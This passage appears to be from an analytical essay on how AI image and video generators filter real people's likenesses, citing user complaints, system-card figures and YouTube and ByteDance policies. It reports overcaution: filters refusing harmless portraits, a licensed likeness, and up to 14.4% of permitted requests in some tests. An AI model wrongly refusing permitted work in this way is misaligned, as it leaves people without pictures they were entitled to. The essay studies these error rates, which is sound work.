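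The complaints started before 2026. In *Veo3.1*, Piyush_Vaish quotes a late-2025 message refusing input images with "celebrity or their likenesses", although the person pictured was not a celebrity. Read literally, that rule could cover lookalikes, in which case Google might not count such a block as an error.

Filters may refuse some harmless portraits for reasons unrelated to identity. In *Nano Banana Pro in Flow*, a subscriber reports that in July 2026 the tool accepted a portrait of a smiling woman on a white background but rejected one of a smiling woman holding a notebook and one of a farmer in a wheat field. The rejection message referred only to policies in general, so a user who had read about celebrity blocks could easily blame face matching.

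Some harmful blocks don't involve a false match. In the forum post *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, Xerost describes building a service around an artist who had licensed their likeness for AI videos. The filter rejected the artist's photograph. If the licence is as described, the filter matched the right person but blocked a harmless request. Google's Veo documentation mentions an allowlist for approved projects that might solve the problem, but the reply to the post only directed Xerost to a sales representative or another forum.

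These complaints show that users run into the message, but not how often. If Flow made a million clips a day, a dozen complaints would be compatible with a false block rate of one in 100,000 or one in ten, since most people who lose a clip never post about it. The reports also vary in quality. One by VASANTH_JANY still contains an unfilled template, in which the writer was supposed to choose between "fully AI-generated" and "my own original, custom images".

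### OpenAI's safety reasoning model

OpenAI checks requests for ChatGPT Images before and after generation. The later check uses the multimodal model mentioned earlier, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model. The model examines the input text and images as well as the finished picture, and is trained to consider the intent of a prompt.

OpenAI's *System Card* (April 2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a test with prompts designed to produce many kinds of forbidden pictures, including violent and sexual ones. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide which pictures broke its policies. It then measured recall, the share of those pictures that its safeguards detected. The last column covers thinking mode, in which the model reasons and uses tools before drawing.

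| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Recall of the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Recall of the image and prompt checks together | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Forbidden pictures that both checks missed | 27 | 58 |
| "Safe output", out of all pictures | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The safeguards missed about three times as large a share of the forbidden pictures in thinking mode. The safe-output rate was the same because the model generated fewer forbidden pictures in that mode.

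In the September card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI reports that unsafe pictures got past the safeguards for 1.09% of adversarial prompts with one version of the model and 1.41% with the other. The figure for ChatGPT Images 2.0 was 1.64%, and neither improvement was statistically significant. Fabricated or compromising depictions of real people fall into an "other" category, which also includes religious satire and jailbreak attempts. The two new versions showed unsafe pictures for 1.64% and 1.53% of the prompts in that category, but the figures don't show how many of those pictures depicted real people.

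None of these figures measures how often the safeguards block harmless pictures. "Safe output" counts any picture that broke no policy or was caught, so a filter that blocked everything would score 100%. In the April test, 2,427 of the standard-mode pictures broke no policy, but OpenAI does not report how many of them the safeguards would have stopped. Two filters could have identical results in both cards even if one blocked 0.01% of ordinary portraits and the other blocked 5%.

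Even a count of false blocks on adversarial prompts would be a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports wrongful refusals on both kinds of prompt. With all safeguards on, the system wrongly refused 14.4% of permitted requests in tests based on human attackers' conversations, 17.0% in tests based on synthetic conversations, and 0.7% in tests modelled on real use. The adversarial rates were 20 to 24 times as high, presumably because permitted requests in such tests tend to resemble forbidden ones.

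The bias could be in the opposite direction for chance resemblance, because a prompt designed to produce a violent scene may generate an image that doesn't show a clear face, while an innocent request for a lighthouse keeper produces one that does.

The 0.7% figure doesn't fill the gap either, because it covers all of OpenAI's policies together and only text prompts without uploaded photographs. At the time, OpenAI also allowed most pictures of adult public figures and let those who objected opt out, so there was less reason for its system to block a lookalike.

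OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) covers a video generator with a much stricter rule. Sora 2 blocked real people unless they had consented through a feature called cameo. The card doesn't report how often this rule blocked invented people, but it does report how often the output checks correctly passed benign videos under policies on subjects such as sex and self-harm. In tests on adversarial prompts, they passed between 94.6% and 99.1% of benign videos, depending on the policy. Under the policy on sexual content that used somebody's likeness, they passed 97.6%.

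OpenAI kept a similar rule for public figures for as long as Sora ran, according to its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). It closed Sora in April 2026. Neither of OpenAI's 2026 system cards for ChatGPT Images includes a measure of false blocks.

### DALL·E 3 and celebrities nobody asked for

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes the oldest and most informative public test of celebrity likenesses, a trial of an early version in which users made more than 100,000 requests. Fewer than 2.6% of the images, about 3,500, contained public figures. Some appeared even though the prompt didn't name them, for example when it asked for "a famous pop-star". OpenAI responded by refusing more requests, extending its blocklist, rewriting prompts and using a classifier that removed public figures from the output.

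It then ran two tests of 500 prompts each. The first used synthetic prompts that requested public figures, and the share of pictures showing one fell from 2.5% with the early version to zero. With 500 prompts, zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. The second used prompts from the trial that were likely to produce public figures, and about 0.7% did. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of the prompts, the image generator's safeguards blocked another 29.0%, and the rest gave pictures without public figures.

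The safeguards stopped nearly 63% of the prompts in the second test. Some of the blocked prompts might have produced a harmless picture, but OpenAI did not report how many, and there is no picture to inspect when a prompt is refused before generation.

The trial's 2.6% is the closest figure to a published base rate, and is far higher than the 0.1% in the earlier examples. If a filter had an FPIR of 1% and caught 95% of real depictions, about 72% of its blocks would be correct at this base rate, compared with about 9% at 0.1%. But the trial's users were a small early group, and the count included every public figure OpenAI recognized, not only people on some list, so current services might have a very different rate.

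### Why YouTube can tolerate more false matches

YouTube's likeness detection looks for videos in which AI has altered or generated an enrolled person's face. According to YouTube, an adult enrols by providing a government identity document and a short video of their face. YouTube makes a template from that video and the person's existing uploads, then scans each newly uploaded video once. The enrolled person reviews a list of possible matches and can request a video's removal or leave it up. YouTube may refuse a request, for example if the video is a parody.

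The gallery has grown quickly. YouTube opened its likeness detection tool to creators in its revenue-sharing programme in October 2025 and to a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists in March 2026 (Rijo, *Likeness detection*, 2026). In April it added entertainers, who don't need a channel of their own (YouTube, *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry*, 2026). In May, PPC Land reported that YouTube had extended the tool to all eligible creators aged 18 or over.

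With each of these expansions, an automatic filter would block more harmless videos. Having the enrolled person review matches avoids most of these mistaken blocks. Suppose users upload a million videos a day, each showing one person who is not enrolled, and the false match rate (FMR) is one in a million.

| Enrolled people | Harmless videos an automatic filter would block | False matches each enrolled person would review |
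|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 1 a day |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1 a day |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 a day |

The last column stays the same because Anna sees only the videos that match her own face. Her workload depends on how many videos people upload, not on how many others have enrolled, since each new person reviews their own matches. If enrolled people correctly dismissed 99% of their false matches, about 1% of harmless videos would face a removal request with a million people enrolled, instead of 63% being blocked.

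A person whose face matches many strangers could have hundreds of videos to review, far more than the average, while most people had none. YouTube lets users filter the list by views and by the channel's subscriber count, which would help them find the matches that matter most.

In Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*, YouTube vice president Amjad Hanif describes most detected videos as "fairly benign or additive to their overall business", and creators had asked to remove relatively few. These remarks don't give a false match rate, because a harmless video can be a correct match, such as a fan's edit of a real clip. YouTube also warns that its list of detected videos may include genuine footage of the enrolled person.

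In September 2026 YouTube added voice to its likeness detection system. Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, describes this as a way to improve match accuracy. Requiring both face and voice to match would remove many coincidental matches, but it would also miss a fake that has the person's face and a different voice.

Review does not remove all risk for the uploader. Rijo (2026) reports in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* that a claim filed by the enrolled person or a representative can block a video completely. In August 2026, YouTube announced four grounds for disputing such a claim. One is that the claimed face or voice does not appear in the video, which an uploader would use after a false match. YouTube has not disclosed how many disputes succeed.

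This arrangement would not work unchanged for a generator. People upload videos to YouTube mainly to show them to others, but a generated picture may be private, and sending it to Anna for review would expose the user's work to a stranger. Releasing the picture while she decides could let a sexual deepfake circulate. Google accepts complaints from adults whose likeness somebody has generated in the Gemini app, but they must first find out that the picture exists.

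Legislation could enlarge the group of people that filters protect. The NO FAKES Act, a US bill that YouTube supports, would create a federal right over digital replicas of a person's voice and likeness, and Denmark's government proposed a similar right for everyone in 2025. A provider that chose to comply by comparing every generated face with the whole population would need a far larger gallery of reference faces, though a right to have fakes taken down would not by itself require this.

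### ByteDance's restriction on real faces

Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's video generator, had a simpler rule at first. According to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026), the operators of the Chinese app stopped accepting "real-human-like photos or videos" as references. They did so after the founder of a Chinese media company uploaded a photo of his face in February 2026 and the model produced a voice almost identical to his. Users who wanted an avatar of themselves then had to record their own face and voice. Sixth Tone also reported that the app blocked uploads of celebrities' faces.

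The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA accused ByteDance of using its members' likenesses without permission. ByteDance replied that it was strengthening its safeguards, according to a statement quoted in Fortune's *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok's new tool is at the gates* (2026). When ByteDance added the model, Seedance 2.0, to its editing app CapCut, the app's announcement, *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026), said that users could not initially make videos from images or videos containing real faces.

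This restriction blocks many legitimate uses, and it blocks the same ones whether ByteDance wants to protect a thousand people or everyone alive. A user can't animate their own portrait or a photograph of a grandmother. Invented characters can also be blocked if the software mistakes a realistic generated face for a photograph. An artist could describe a lighthouse keeper in a text prompt, but might be unable to upload her picture to keep her face the same in the next scene.

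ByteDance later offered a way around the restriction through ComfyUI, a program for building image and video workflows. ComfyUI's developers say users can upload AI-generated portraits unless ByteDance's server identifies them as protected content, but don't explain how the server identifies such content. Real people must pass a short check on camera, and the system then compares each new photograph with the verified face.

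That last step compares the photograph with a single person, so its error rates don't grow as more people verify themselves. Its errors also have different consequences, since a false match lets somebody use a stranger's photograph and a miss blocks a legitimate one. In a comment on the announcement, a visual effects producer objects that an actor's written consent should be enough, and worries about having to call the actor back for pictures with make-up, glasses or a different age. Another commenter asks how the check would work for a photograph of their grandmother.

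### What providers would have to publish

An outsider could calculate capability loss from four numbers, without knowing how the filter works. Let *q* be the share of all requests that the provider blocks for resemblance, *w* the share of those blocks that are wrong, *r* the share of wrongly blocked users who get an acceptable picture by trying again, and *h* the share of all requests that are harmless. Then

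$$\text{capability loss}=\frac{q\,w\,(1-r)}{h}$$

If a provider blocks 0.5% of requests for apparent resemblance to a real person, and 80% of those blocks are wrong, then it wrongly blocks 0.4% of all requests. If half of the affected users succeed later and 99% of all requests are harmless, about 0.2% of harmless requests are never fulfilled (0.005 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.99).

To supply these numbers and make them interpretable, a provider would need to publish:

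- how many requests it receives, and what share of them are harmless
- how many it blocks for resemblance, separately from blocks for sex, violence or children, and separately for prompts, uploads and outputs
- how many of those blocks are wrong, based on a random sample whose reviewers can see the prompt, any uploads and the blocked picture
- how often users get an acceptable picture afterwards, with persistent characters counted separately.

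Predicting the loss after the provider protects more people would take further figures:

- whether the filter searches a gallery at all, and if so how many people and photographs it holds
- the FPIR for the generator's own faces at the threshold in use, with the number of searches behind it
- the FNIR at the same threshold
- how the false blocks are spread across users, enrolled people and demographic groups.

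None of this would reveal who is in the gallery. Even the block rate alone would help, because the loss cannot exceed *q*/*h*. If a provider disclosed only that it blocks 0.5% of requests for resemblance and that nearly all requests are harmless, that would show that its filter blocks at most about one in 200 harmless requests.
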